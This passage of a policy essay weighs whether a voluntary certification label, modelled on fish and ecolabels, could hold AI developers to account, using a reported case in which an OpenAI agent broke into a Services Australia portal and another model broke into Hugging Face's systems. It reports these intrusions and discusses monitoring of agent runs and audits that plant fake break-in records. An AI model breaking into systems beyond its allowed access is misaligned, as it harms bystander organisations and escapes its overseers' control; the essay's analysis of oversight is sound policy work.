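| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
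| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its server | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security problems. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. The government caused some of the delay, since the news took nine days to reach his office from that mailbox.

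#### What a licence would have required

Only a certificate for the whole company could have covered this internal agent. The licence could then have set a deadline for telling any victim. The EU's code gives developers five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it to European authorities. Under the same deadline, Services Australia would have been told by 17 August, more than three weeks sooner.

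That clause would not have shortened the longest delay, the first 54 days, because OpenAI apparently did not yet know about the breach. The licence would also have needed to require monitoring, such as screening every run of an agent with internet access within a week. If the screening had recognised the break-in, the agency could have known by about 1 July. OpenAI would also have had a warning before another of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month.

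A smaller clause could have required the developer to get a reply from a named security officer at the victim organization. This would have saved a day or two, with almost no extra burden.

#### Who would have known

Probably nobody knew about the intrusion until August. Services Australia had not detected it, and a certifier that visited OpenAI in July and asked for its list of incidents would not have found it on the list.

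The certifier could have asked for the raw records instead, but there were too many to read. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An auditor who read 10,000 runs chosen at random from one billion would have had a one-in-100,000 chance of reading the one with the breach. Sampling works for common faults, such as badly handled alerts, but finding a single serious event among billions of runs requires searching all of them with software. The auditor's job would be to test that software, which could be done by planting records of a fake break-in among the real ones and checking whether the developer found them.

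OpenAI knew by 12 August at the latest. With continuous access to the company's incident log, the certifier would have known too and could have started the five-day clock itself. Without that access, only OpenAI would have known that a deadline existed, and the certifier could not have told a late report from a prompt one.

#### Whether a suspension would have been believable

A standard owner would have had good reasons to hesitate to suspend OpenAI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor, although he also called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI would probably have been one of the largest licensees, so suspending it might have cost the owner more than any likely scandal over a statistics portal. The breach also did not make ChatGPT worse for its paying customers, so while some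 would have left in protest, most had no practical reason to leave.

Suspension could also have made the scheme less useful. A developer that loses its certificate has less reason to let auditors in, and their access matters more than usual after a break-in. The MSC handles lesser faults by setting conditions, which could work here too. The scheme's owner could have made the breach public, given OpenAI 60 days to screen all its agents' runs, and suspended the certificate only if it missed the deadline. OpenAI responded to public pressure without a label. It apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

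OpenAI discovered the breach by going back through old records. If such a discovery led straight to suspension, developers would have a reason not to check their records. A licence should therefore treat a fault that a developer finds and reports promptly much more leniently than one it conceals or reports late. In this case, the 29 days between the internal record and the email would have been the clearest ground for a penalty.

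Such a penalty would be more believable if it were automatic. A licence could provide that the certificate lapses when a developer misses the deadline for notifying a victim, and returns after the certifier has reviewed the case. The owner would then not have to choose between enforcing its rules and keeping its largest customer, although it could still rewrite the rules afterwards. A lapse of two or three weeks would cost a developer little in lost sales, but it could matter more if government contracts required the developer to report each lapse.

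### Harm to people who bought nothing

The agent harmed Services Australia as a bystander, regardless of whether it was also an OpenAI customer. A label depends on buyers for its influence, so it works best when the people who choose a product are also the ones who suffer if it is bad. But a developer's worst failures could fall mostly on people who have never used its products and so cannot punish it by switching to a competitor.

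This is the main argument for dealing with such harm by law. A law can impose fines in proportion to the damage, whether or not the developer's customers care, and it also covers developers that would never apply for a label. In November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age reports that the regulator could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents to the government quickly. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, so developers would not choose their own auditor. Officials also suggested a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

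Fish labels have a similar problem, since overfishing mainly hurts other fishers and future generations. They work to the extent that shoppers, or supermarkets acting on their behalf, care about strangers. Green Seal's first years show the risk of relying on shoppers. Governments are in a better position because they buy AI services and also answer to the people whom a rogue agent might harm. By requiring a certificate from its suppliers, a government could give developers that want its business a financial reason to avoid harming bystanders, without passing a new law, but it would have no such influence over developers that don't.

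Laws also have gaps. In the Australian announcement, the recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

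A national law may also be hard to enforce against a foreign company whose agent runs on computers abroad. A licence is a contract, so it can oblige a developer to notify victims anywhere, including in countries with no AI law, and it can take effect as soon as the developer signs.

Supporters of labels can also argue that voluntary schemes have influenced law before. The American law on dolphin-safe tuna followed claims that companies were already making. Federal officials consulted Green Seal and 24 other organisations when they designed their first trial of greener purchasing, and the EPA reviewed Green Seal's standards when it wrote criteria for photocopier paper in 1999. A label gives lawmakers requirements that somebody has already tried to audit, which is useful because even the MSC can publish a standard that its own certifiers find unworkable.

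The history supports this only in part. Stewart credits Green Seal with "at least a small influence" on federal purchasing. But a purchasing policy is much weaker than a legal duty, since a manufacturer can sell to someone else. A private label also doesn't have to come first. Germany's government created its Blue Angel label in 1978, more than a decade before Green Seal existed, and Japan and Canada had government programmes by 1988.

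AI developers might use a label to argue that no law is needed, or they might fight the label itself, depending on whether they expected the label or the law to be stricter. In the United States, industry fought ecolabels. Around 1996, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble and a trade association formed a coalition that grew to represent about 3,000 companies. The coalition preferred the government's guidelines on environmental advertising to ecolabels and lobbied for trade rules that would restrict the labels. Green Seal's former president said that resisting this campaign took a lot of time and money.

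A label could help most directly by training people to apply a future law. After the Australian announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. An auditor who had spent two years looking for planted break-ins in a developer's records would be well qualified for that work.
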